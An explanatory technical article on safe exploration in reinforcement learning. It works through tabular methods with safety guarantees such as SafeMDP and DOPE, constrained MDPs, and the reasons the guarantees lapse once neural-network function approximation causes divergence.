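# Safe exploration from tables to deep reinforcement learning: function approximation and lost guarantees

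## What is safe exploration in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Trying out actions is called exploration. A bad action does no damage in a simulator, but a real robot can break itself or injure someone while it is still learning. Safe exploration means meeting safety requirements during learning as well as at the end.

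When a problem is small enough to store a separate estimate for every combination of situation and action in a table, researchers can prove that certain algorithms stay safe while they learn and end near the best safe behaviour. Most practical problems are far too big for that. Deep reinforcement learning handles them by replacing the table with a neural network, but the proofs no longer apply as they stand.

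### A robot beside a cliff

*Cliff Walking*, a practice problem in the widely used software library Gymnasium, takes place on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. A simulated robot starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The ten cells between the two corners are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, so shorter routes are better. A step into the cliff earns −100 and returns the robot to the start. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the robot reaches the goal.

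The robot's position is the *state*. It can act from 37 states, which are the cells of the three upper rows and the starting cell. In each state it has four *actions* (up, down, left, right). A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. A policy that steps up, walks along the edge and steps down at the goal takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. One that goes round by the top row takes 17 steps, for a return of −17.

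Algorithms usually give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted return from that state onwards. Values obey the *Bellman equation*, which ties each state to its successors:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

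Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A state's value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. For the edge-walking policy, the cell directly above the goal has value −1. With γ = 0.9, the cell to its left has value −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and so on back to the start.

A learning agent does not know *P*, so it has to estimate values from experience. Q-learning, the best-known method for tables, keeps one estimate *Q(s, a)* for each state and action, which makes 37 × 4 = 148 entries on this grid. After each step it adjusts one of them:

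$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The target contains an estimate from the same table, and updating one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end, but it also passes errors from one entry to another.

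Q-learning is also *off-policy learning*, which means learning about one policy from data that another policy gathered. The formula estimates the value of always taking the best-looking action afterwards, but the robot has to behave differently to find out about the alternatives, for instance by picking a random action one time in ten.

On the cliff grid, this combination can produce correct estimates while the robot's behaviour remains dangerous. If the robot keeps trying every action everywhere and the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the 148 estimates converge to the correct values, and the best policy according to them is the 13-step walk along the edge. But the robot still takes random actions. At each of the ten cells above the cliff it has a 2.5% chance of stepping down, so roughly one crossing in five includes a fall.

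### Expected cost and outright failure

Part of the problem is that saved steps can make up for the −100 penalty for a fall. Suppose the edge route led to a fall on one crossing in thirty and the top route never did. The edge route would still have the higher expected return, because it saves four steps every time, while the falls subtract less than four points per crossing on average.

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) takes safety out of the reward and gives it a number of its own. Each step has a reward $r_t$ and a separate non-negative cost $c_t$, and the task is to find a policy that solves

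$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

The first expectation is the expected return and the second is the expected cumulative cost. The limit *d* is the safety budget. If a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a budget of *d* = 0.1 allows an average of one fall in ten episodes. The *cost value* of a state is defined like its ordinary value, but with costs in place of rewards. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that separating costs from rewards keeps an agent from offsetting harmful behaviour with high reward.

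A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a budget of 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the general version, in which a policy with no cost in 95% of runs and cost *L* in the rest meets the budget whenever 0.05*L* is at most the limit. With a limit of 25, *L* can be as high as 500.

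Trained policies can also stay within budget on average while far exceeding it in their worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard deep method, on a simulated navigation task with the same budget of 25. Over three training runs, the mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

Many applications have a stricter requirement, that the agent never enter a failure state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways of writing a safety requirement. These include the CMDP's limit on expected total cost, a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and a requirement that the cost stay under a threshold at every step with probability one. The stricter versions usually reduce reward. "Violation" can therefore mean either a single failure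 event or an expected cost above the limit, and a policy can keep its expected cost within the limit while still causing many failures.

The probability of failure connects the loose and strict requirements. If each failure costs 1 and costs are not discounted, the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures, so a budget below 1 also caps the failure probability. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that, with a suitable failure cost, the expected cumulative cost equals the probability of failure. This happens, for example, when the first failure ends the episode. A budget of 0.01 then permits one failed episode in a hundred on average. Only *d* = 0 rules out failure, because non-negative costs average zero only if they are zero with probability 1.

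Discounting weakens the constraint further. A limit on discounted cost is convenient but, according to *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), not enough for lasting safety along a trajectory. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 adds less than a hundredth of its cost to the sum.

Gymnasium's optional slippery version of the grid shows what zero failures would require. The robot sometimes moves at right angles to its chosen direction. In the row above the cliff, moving right can therefore send it over the edge, but moving up cannot. In the starting cell, even moving up can send it over, and the only safe choice is to push left against the wall until a slip carries it upwards. So a policy with no falls exists, but a robot that has not yet learned that the ground is slippery has no reason to choose it and may fall on its first step.

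For this reason, every guarantee of safe exploration depends on prior knowledge. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. The prior knowledge often includes a *safe prior policy*, which meets the constraint from the start but usually earns low reward. Wendl and colleagues obtain such a policy from previously collected data or a simulator.

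### From a table to a network

Proofs are easier with a table because changing one of the 148 entries doesn't change the other 147, and because the robot can visit every state and try every action many times.

Both properties disappear quickly as problems grow. If the robot sees through a camera, its state is an image, and even a ten-by-ten image in pure black and white has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, more than 10³⁰. Continuous states also require huge tables. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and cutting each of these 14 numbers into ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ cells. A grid this coarse may still miss the difference between touching an object and crushing it. Almost every state the agent meets is new to it, so a table would hold no information about that state.

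*Function approximation* replaces the separate entries with a formula that has adjustable parameters. In deep reinforcement learning the formula is a neural network, which takes in the state and outputs estimates for the actions. The network learns by adjusting its weights. Because every state shares these weights, an update after one visit also changes the estimates for states the robot has not visited, which lets the network generalise. After falls in three columns of the cliff grid, a network that receives row and column numbers may predict that stepping down is just as bad in the other seven, which would spare the robot a fall in each.

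Hundreds of uneventful steps along the edge may also raise the estimates for stepping off it, since the inputs differ by a single row and the robot has little or no experience of the cliff itself. Combined with bootstrapping and off-policy learning, this spill-over can even prevent the estimates from settling.

### Measuring what the agent does not know

Methods with safety proofs need a bound on how wrong their estimates might be. A *confidence set* contains all the models, or all the values, that are consistent with the data at a stated confidence level. If the robot has moved 100 times without slipping, any slip probability up to about 3% is consistent with that record at the 95% level. A cautious method accepts a policy only if it is safe for every probability in that range.

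With a table, an algorithm can build such a set from the number of visits to each entry. Continuous states require an assumption about how states resemble each other, and the usual tool is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every input. A function called the kernel determines how smooth the predictions are. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows farther away.

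Vignola and colleagues rely on a known result about these models. Write *z* for a state and action together, *f* for the true dynamics, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ for the model's mean and uncertainty at episode *n*. If the noise is Gaussian and *f* is regular enough for the chosen kernel, with a known bound on its complexity, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$|f(z)-\mu_n(z)|\le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(z)$$

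for every *z* and every *n* at once, where $\beta_n$ is a multiplier given by the theory. A model whose stated uncertainty contains the truth everywhere in this way is *calibrated*. An ordinary neural network comes with no such bound. Researchers often substitute an *ensemble*, several networks trained on the same task, and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty.

### Three promises

A proof about a safe learning algorithm can promise three different things:

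- Convergence: the estimates, or the policy, settle as data accumulate.
- A safe final policy: the policy at the end of learning is near-optimal and meets the safety requirement.
- Safety during learning: every policy used on the way meets the safety requirement as well.

Either of the first two can hold without the third. For example, Q-learning's estimates can converge on the cliff while the robot keeps falling. Conversely, a robot that never leaves its starting cell on the ordinary grid is safe throughout but never learns the task. For a CMDP, safety during learning means that the policy $\pi_n$ used in episode *n* has expected cost at most *d*, for every *n*. Wendl and colleagues describe the central asymmetry as being able to tolerate poor reward during learning, but not poor safety.

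Most constrained methods guarantee at most a safe final policy. The popular Lagrangian approach does not guarantee safety during training because it responds to violations that have already happened. It subtracts a penalty from the objective, λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds *d*, and raises the multiplier λ when the measured cost is above this limit. Wachi and colleagues list about eighteen methods that learn by interaction under an expected-cost constraint. Only one, a tabular method called DOPE, guarantees safety during training. Five guarantee it only after convergence. The remaining dozen, including CPO and the standard Lagrangian methods, have neither guarantee. These deep methods aim for a safe final policy but do not guarantee one. Tetteh and Fleming likewise note that Lagrangian training with nonlinear function approximation does not guarantee even the constraint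 on mean cost.

Guarantees of safety during learning also vary in strength. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with high probability. This is a much stronger guarantee than most methods offer, but it limits only the average cost. A robot could stay within a budget of 0.1 expected falls per episode and still fall about 100 times in 1,000 episodes. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the harder problem of satisfying the constraints with probability one, even during training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as settings that require this.

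## How do methods for small problems guarantee safety while learning?

The safety proofs for small problems rely on counts of how often the agent has tried each action in each state, but these counts alone cannot guarantee that the first try of an action is safe.

### What a hundred tries can establish

Suppose a robot tries one action *n* times in the same state, and each try fails independently with an unknown probability *q*. The share of failures it observes is $\hat q$. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result in probability theory, limits the difference between the two. With probability at least 1 − δ,

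$$|\hat q-q|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 100 tries leave an uncertainty of about ±0.136 in the estimated failure probability. If a robot fails five times in 100 tries, it can conclude only that the true failure probability is below about 19%. The uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,400 tries. If the action fails 5% of the time, about 920 of those tries will fail.

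The width of Hoeffding's interval does not depend on how rare the failures were, so it gives a much looser limit than the 3% that follows from 100 moves without a slip. *Bernstein's inequality* gives a narrower interval when the outcomes vary little, and some of the safety proofs use it.

A safety proof also requires the intervals to hold for every table entry at once. The usual method is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the entries. On the cliff grid, which has 148 entries, this raises the number of tries needed per entry from 18,400 to about 43,400.

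Before the learner first tries an action, the interval for that action's probability of failure runs from 0 to 1. If the table's entries are unrelated, experience with other actions doesn't narrow it. A learner that is not allowed to fail therefore needs data and prior knowledge, such as a safe prior policy or the knowledge that similar states are similarly safe.

### Why Q-learning's guarantee conflicts with safety

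Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. But an action that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries, and is certain to fail eventually if tried forever. An agent that must never fail therefore cannot keep trying such an action, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies. A positive cost budget allows some risky tries, but only at a limited rate.

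Other exploration guarantees have a similar problem. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most of them assume an *ergodic* environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Mistakes in the cliff grid aren't permanent because the software returns a fallen robot to the start, but a real helicopter that crashes during training cannot recover on its own.

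A safe learner also has to aim for the best policy it can reach safely from what it knows at the start, which may not be the best policy overall. If the best route lies beyond ground that a robot may not cross, no safe algorithm can find that route.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as being able to return. Their agent starts with a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over possible models of the environment. It has a home state $s_0$, and an operator may recall it at a random time *T*. An exploration policy is safe at level *p* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

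$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ using } \pi_r)\big]\ge p$$

Here *P* is a model drawn from the belief, and $s_T$ is the state in which the recall finds the agent.

The robot needs a single return policy for all the possible models. Suppose it knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is a trap, but not which is which. A way home exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it. A test that only required a return route in each model would wrongly count this situation as safe.

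Checking the condition exactly is too hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets it is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as problems grow. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the uncertain model with its average $\bar P$ and adds a negative correction wherever the belief is uncertain:

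$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

If a move either always works or always fails, and the robot's belief gives it a probability *q* of working, the correction is −2*q*(1 − *q*), which is zero when the robot is certain and −0.5 when the odds are even. The corrected probability of getting home is never higher than the true one under the belief, so every policy that passes the stricter test is safe, but some safe policies fail it. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the correction was twice as large as necessary in their grid experiments.

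The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Update the belief with the latest observations.
2. Find the return policy with the highest corrected probability of reaching home from each state.
3. Find the exploration policy that earns the most *exploration bonus*, an artificial reward for visiting little-known states, while keeping the corrected return probability at *p* or higher.
4. Take one action and start again.

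Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover, using a real terrain map, 2 km by 1 km, divided into 5,000 squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. Without the safety constraint, it soon got stuck in one. With *p* = 0.98, it stayed mobile and reduced the uncertainty of its height map more than twice as much as it did without the constraint. With *p* = 0.70, the reduction was about eleven times as large as without the constraint. Safe exploration at *p* = 1 was not possible on this terrain.

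The guarantee depends on how accurate the initial belief is. It also applies to each plan separately. The rover made a new plan at each of 15,000 steps, so a 98% chance of return for each plan does not guarantee a 98% chance for the whole journey. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, draw the same distinction between safety per iteration and safety over all iterations.

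### Growing a safe set

SafeMDP, an algorithm proposed by Turchetta and colleagues, has a safety guarantee for the whole run but needs more prior knowledge. The agent knows exactly where every action leads, but it does not know the safety feature *g(s)*, a number for each state that must never fall below a threshold *h*. For a rover, this number might describe how steep the ground is. The agent can take noisy measurements of the feature at the states it visits.

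The agent begins in a *safe seed*, a set of states that are known to be safe and that it can travel between without leaving the set. The safety feature must also vary smoothly, with a known bound on its complexity under the Gaussian process's kernel and a known *Lipschitz constant* *L*, which means that the feature changes by at most *L* per unit of distance.

Smoothness lets the agent judge a state before visiting it. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the feature changes by at most 1 per cell. If the Gaussian process gives a lower limit of 2.5 at some cell, every cell up to two cells away has a value of at least 0.5 and is safe. A cell three cells away might have a value of −0.5, so the agent is not yet allowed to go there.

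SafeMDP works as follows:

1. Compute a lower limit $l_t(s)$ and an upper limit $u_t(s)$ for the feature at every state.
2. Certify each state *s* that has a state *s′* in the current safe set with $l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$, where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between them.
3. Add a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one step from the current set and can get back through certified states. The second condition is *returnability*.
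4. Look for *expanders*, the safe states where a measurement as high as $u_t$ would certify at least one new state. In the example, the cell is an expander if its upper limit is 3.2, because a value that high would certify cells three cells away.
5. Travel to the most uncertain expander by the shortest path through safe states, take a measurement and start again. Stop when the uncertainty at every expander is at most a chosen accuracy ε.

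Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits meets the threshold. With the same probability, there is a finite number of measurements after which the safe set $\hat S_t$ satisfies

$$\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)\subseteq \hat S_t\subseteq \bar R_0(S_0)$$

Here $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is the largest set that any algorithm could certify from the seed $S_0$ if it knew the feature to within ε, and $\bar R_0(S_0)$ is the largest set it could certify if it knew the feature perfectly. A safe plateau behind an impassable ridge belongs to neither set, so failing to reach it does not count against the algorithm.

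The version with the proof is extremely cautious. Its limits are $\mu\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma$, where μ and σ are the Gaussian process's mean and uncertainty, and

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$$

Here *B* bounds the feature's complexity, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that *t* measurements can provide about the feature, not a discount factor. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, the formula would give a β of more than 130,000 at the hundredth measurement with δ = 0.05, which would put the limits more than 360σ from the mean.

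Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which puts the limits only 1.4σ from the mean, and tuned the kernel's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. Their results therefore do not test the version that the proof covers. On a Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, the simulated rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. When they removed the returnability condition, the rover quickly got stuck. Without the expanders, it remained safe but covered much less ground. These comparisons suggest that both parts are useful, though they come from a single piece of terrain.

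Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Because the number of states is finite and only neighbours count, each new measurement changes only a few stored sums, and the update takes constant time.

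Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, first explores and then looks for a high-reward policy inside the certified set. They proved that it stays above the safety threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee no longer requires the bound on complexity under a kernel, but it still assumes a safe seed, known transitions and a known Lipschitz constant. Averaging over neighbours up to a distance λ away also adds an error of up to *L*λ, which more data cannot remove. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method, in much less time and with no safety violations.

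### Exploring within a cost budget

A robot on slippery ground does not know where its actions lead, so neither SafeMDP nor CoLSafe-MDP applies. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) treats the transition probabilities, rewards and costs as unknown, but uses the CMDP's looser safety requirement, a budget *d* on the expected cost of each episode. It also assumes that the agent has a safe baseline policy and knows its expected cost $d_b$, which is strictly below *d*.

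The name DOPE stands for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". The algorithm is optimistic about reward, which draws the agent towards actions it has seldom tried, and pessimistic about cost, which keeps it within the budget. Each episode lasts *H* steps and proceeds as follows:

1. Count how often the agent has taken each action in each state at each step of an episode, and how often each next state followed.
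2. Estimate the transition probabilities from these counts, and use Bernstein's inequality to build a confidence set around them. Do the same for rewards and costs with Hoeffding's inequality.
3. Raise the estimated cost of every action according to its uncertainty, and add a bonus to its reward.
4. Search all policies, and all transition models in the confidence set, for the pair with the highest optimistic return whose pessimistic cost is at most *d*. Run that policy for one episode.

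In the first episodes the counts are so low that no policy may pass the test in step 4, so the agent runs the baseline policy instead. The pessimistic cost of an action is

$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+b_c(s,a)+H\,b_P(s,a)$$

where $\hat c$ is the average cost so far, $b_c$ its uncertainty and $b_P$ the combined uncertainty of the transition probabilities. The factor *H* is there because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect the cost of all the remaining steps, and each step costs at most 1.

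Step 4 chooses a favourable model, which may understate the danger, so the safety proof has to account for this. The $H\,b_P$ terms have some expected total *e* over an episode. The chosen policy meets the budget with these terms included, so its expected cost under the chosen model is at most *d* − *e*. Bura and colleagues showed that its expected cost under the true model is higher by at most *e*, and is therefore at most *d*.

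With probability at least 1 − 5δ, this holds for every policy the agent uses. Over *K* episodes, the total shortfall in return compared with the best safe policy, called the *regret*, grows no faster than

$$\frac{S H^3}{d-d_b}\sqrt{AK}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to zero.

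The difference between *d* and $d_b$ gives the agent room to explore. An untried action has a very high pessimistic cost, but a policy can still include it with a small probability if the rest of the episode has a low enough cost. DOPE can allow this because it limits only the average cost, whereas SafeMDP would never allow it.

If the baseline's cost $d_b$ is close to the budget $d$, exploration becomes very slow, because the number of episodes the agent must spend on the baseline policy grows as $S^2AH^4/(d-d_b)^2$. On the slippery cliff grid, with 20 steps per episode, a budget of 0.1 falls and a baseline that never falls, this formula gives about 88 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

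Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on much smaller problems. One had three states, two actions and six steps per episode, for which the formula gives about 4,000. Another was a simulated media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets. The baseline policies used a fifth of the budget. Across 20 runs, DOPE stayed within the budget throughout, while a method that used optimistic estimates of both cost and reward exceeded it substantially. An earlier method, OptPess-LP, was also safe but relied on its baseline policy for so long that it learned much more slowly.

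A simpler way to stay within an average budget is to choose at random between a new policy and a safe one before each episode. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this method for problems with several competing rewards. If the new policy's cost could be as high as $\bar c>d$ and the safe policy's cost is $d_s$, the agent runs the safe policy with probability

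$$\psi=\frac{\bar c-d}{\bar c-d_s}$$

If the budget is 0.1, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.02, and the new policy's expected cost could be as high as 0.5, then ψ, the probability of using the safe policy, is about 0.83. The average cost stays within the budget, but about one episode in six uses the new policy, and the expected cost of that episode could be five times the budget.

Li and colleagues proved that every policy the agent runs is safe with high probability, in this averaged sense, and that the final policy's distance from the best safe one shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over *T* episodes, so halving the distance takes four times as many episodes. They also showed that an agent that knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost can still avoid violations by running that policy until it has a cautious estimate of the cost. If the agent knows neither, it may exceed the budget while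 it searches for a safe policy, but the total excess stays below a constant however long learning continues.

### How many episodes learning takes

Researchers have also worked out how many episodes a learner needs to solve a finite CMDP. The best results promise a safe policy at the end but not safety on the way. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove two such results for a policy whose return is within ε of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes are

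$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

The smaller number applies if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε. It matches the known minimum for problems with no constraint, so a constraint with a little tolerance adds almost no difficulty. The larger number applies if the final policy must not exceed the budget at all. Here ζ is the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve, and the algorithm needs to know ζ in advance. The larger number also matches a known minimum, which holds even for learners that can query a simulator at any state and action.

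The difference is large when the budget is tight. On the cliff grid, with 20 steps per episode and rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the tolerant version takes roughly 1.2 million episodes for ε = 1. With a budget of 0.1 and a policy that never falls, ζ is 0.1 and the exact version takes about 47 billion episodes.

The algorithm that Liu and colleagues use underestimates costs during learning to encourage exploration. They bound the sum of the differences between each episode's expected cost and the budget, so episodes below the budget can offset episodes above it. The final policy meets the budget, but it is a random mixture of all the policies used during learning, some of which may have exceeded it.

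Bura and colleagues' stronger guarantee comes with a weaker bound. Their regret formula implies that about $S^2AH^6/(\varepsilon^2(d-d_b)^2)$ episodes are enough to bring the average shortfall down to ε. If $d-d_b$ equals ζ, this is *SH* times the figure for the exact version, a factor of 740 on the cliff grid. Both figures are upper limits, so they do not show that safety during learning requires this many more episodes.

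### What the proofs have in common

The methods that keep the agent safe throughout learning differ in what they assume and what they mean by safety, but their proofs share several ingredients:

- *A finite number of states.* The agent can store a separate estimate or limit for every state. SafeMDP's guarantee of finishing in finite time also depends on the size of the safely reachable set.
- *Visit counts, or a substitute for them.* In DOPE, the uncertainty of an entry depends directly on how often the agent has tried it. SafeMDP uses the uncertainty of its Gaussian process, which shrinks near the measurements. Some later methods apply Gaussian processes to unknown dynamics as well.
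- *Uniform confidence sets.* The limits must hold for every state and at every stage of learning at once. If a limit is wrong at a single state, an algorithm that looks for promising actions may be drawn to exactly that state.
- *Exact planning.* DOPE solves a linear program over all policies, and SafeMDP computes exact paths through the safe set. Tabular methods that use Lyapunov functions to keep each policy update within the budget likewise rely on exact values. Wendl and colleagues note that scaling methods of this kind to high-dimensional problems is computationally hard.

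## Why can learning stop converging when a network replaces the table?

Repeated updates shrink the errors in a learner's estimates when the estimates are stored in a table, but can make the errors grow when states share a network's weights. A deep learner may therefore compare its safety budget with a cost estimate that never converges.

### Why a table converges

The Bellman equation can be used as an instruction. Take any table of values, right or wrong, compute the right-hand side of the equation for every state, and write the results into a new table. This step is the *Bellman operator*, written $\mathcal T^\pi$. It leaves the true values unchanged, and it shrinks the largest error in any other table:

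$$\max_s\big|(\mathcal T^\pi V)(s)-V^\pi(s)\big|\le\gamma\,\max_s\big|V(s)-V^\pi(s)\big|$$

An operator that brings any two tables closer together by a fixed factor is a *contraction*. The reward term does not depend on the table, so errors enter only through the values of the next states. The average of those errors is never larger than the largest one, and the operator multiplies that average by γ. If the worst entry is wrong by 10 and γ is 0.9, no entry is wrong by more than 9 after one step, or by more than 0.0003 after 100 steps.

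Q-learning applies the operator approximately, updating one entry at a time from one noisy sample. The contraction argument still works because taking a maximum over actions cannot enlarge the largest error either. Shrinking step sizes average out the noise, and updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

How often the robot visits each entry affects how fast the table converges, but not what it converges to, as long as the robot keeps visiting every entry. Off-policy data therefore don't stop a table from converging.

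### How fitting can undo the contraction

Function approximation adds a step after the Bellman operator produces new values. The learner has to adjust its weights so that the formula matches those values as closely as possible. The match is usually imperfect, and the fitting can add more error than the Bellman operator removed.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed this in 1997 with a two-state example. In the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the first state always leads to the second, which always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The formula has a single weight *w* and gives the first state the value *w* and the second the value 2*w*, so it can represent both true values exactly with *w* = 0.

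Suppose γ is 0.9 and *w* starts at 1, so the estimated values are 1 and 2. The Bellman operator gives both states the value 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.8. But the formula cannot produce 1.8 for both states, because its second value is always twice its first. The closest fit, by least squares, is *w* = 1.08. The new estimates are 1.08 and 2.16, so the largest error has grown from 2 to 2.16. Each further round multiplies *w* by 1.08. In general, the multiplier is 1.2γ, so the estimates diverge whenever γ is above 5/6.

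This fit gave both states equal weight. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved that learning converges with *linear* formulas, which multiply fixed features of the state by adjustable coefficients and add up the results, if the fit weights each state by how often the agent visits it under the policy it is evaluating. With that weighting, the Bellman operator and the fit together are a contraction.

### A cost estimate that grows without limit

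In practice, a learner rarely completes a fit before moving on. It makes a small change after each transition, in the way that *temporal-difference learning* (TD learning) prescribes:

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma V_w(s')-V_w(s)\big]\,\nabla_w V_w(s)$$

The last factor is the gradient, which measures how strongly the estimate for state *s* responds to a change in the weight. It is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second. If the learner only ever updates the first state, the rule becomes

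$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(2\gamma w-w)=\big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]\,w$$

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies *w* by 1.08, and 100 updates multiply it by about 2,200. The update raises *w* to close the gap between the estimate and its target, but the target includes γ × 2*w*, so it rises by 1.8 for every 1 that the estimate rises, and the gap widens. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that *w* diverges from any starting point except zero whenever γ is above one half.

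If *w* represents a predicted cost and starts at 0.01, the predicted costs of the two states after 100 updates are 22 and 44. An agent with a cost budget of 0.1 would refuse to enter either state. If *w* starts at −0.01, the predictions are −22 and −44, and both states would pass a safety check with any budget of zero or more. The true cost of both states is zero. The predictions differ only because of the sign of the initial weight, which is usually random in a neural network.

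Updating the second state moves *w* back towards zero. The second state's estimate is 2*w* and its target is 1.8*w*, so each of its updates multiplies *w* by 0.96. One update of each state multiplies *w* by 1.08 × 0.96 ≈ 1.04, so *w* still grows. Two updates of the second state for each update of the first multiply *w* by about 0.995, so it shrinks. With γ = 0.99, *w* shrinks only if the second state is updated more than 20 times as often as the first. An agent that follows the policy makes these extra updates automatically, because it stays in the second state once it gets there.

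Safety measures can remove this correction. Suppose the second state is dangerous, and an operator carries the robot back to the start whenever it arrives there. The robot records many moves into the second state and none out of it. If its software treats the reset as an interruption and still uses 2*w* in the target, only the updates that multiply *w* by 1.08 remain. Treating the reset as the end of the episode, with a fixed penalty, avoids the problem because the target then contains no estimate.

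### The deadly triad

The two-state example diverges because it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard reinforcement learning textbook, named this combination the *deadly triad*. Removing any one of the three prevents the divergence. With a table, the first state's entry would move towards 0.9 times the second state's entry and stop there. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return of zero, so each update would multiply *w* by 0.9. With on-policy data, the second state would get enough updates to keep *w* from diverging.

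Learning can diverge even when a linear formula can represent the true values exactly, as a well-known 1995 example by Leemon Baird shows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a star of six states, in which the policy under evaluation leads from each of the five outer states to the centre. The learner samples all six states equally often, although an agent following the policy would spend nearly all its time in the centre. Rewards are zero and transitions are deterministic, yet the formula's weights grow without bound.

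The survey states that any two parts of the triad are safe together. It contrasts Baird's example with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program that combined bootstrapping with a neural network but learned on-policy, from games against itself. The rule holds for linear formulas but not for neural networks in general. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) points out that convergence cannot be proved for TD learning with a nonlinear network, even when the data are on-policy, and that counterexamples exist. In a linear estimate, the same change to the weights always has the same effect on the output for a given input. In a network, each weight update also changes how strongly the outputs respond to the next one. This adds a term to the analysis that can be large enough to destabilise learning.

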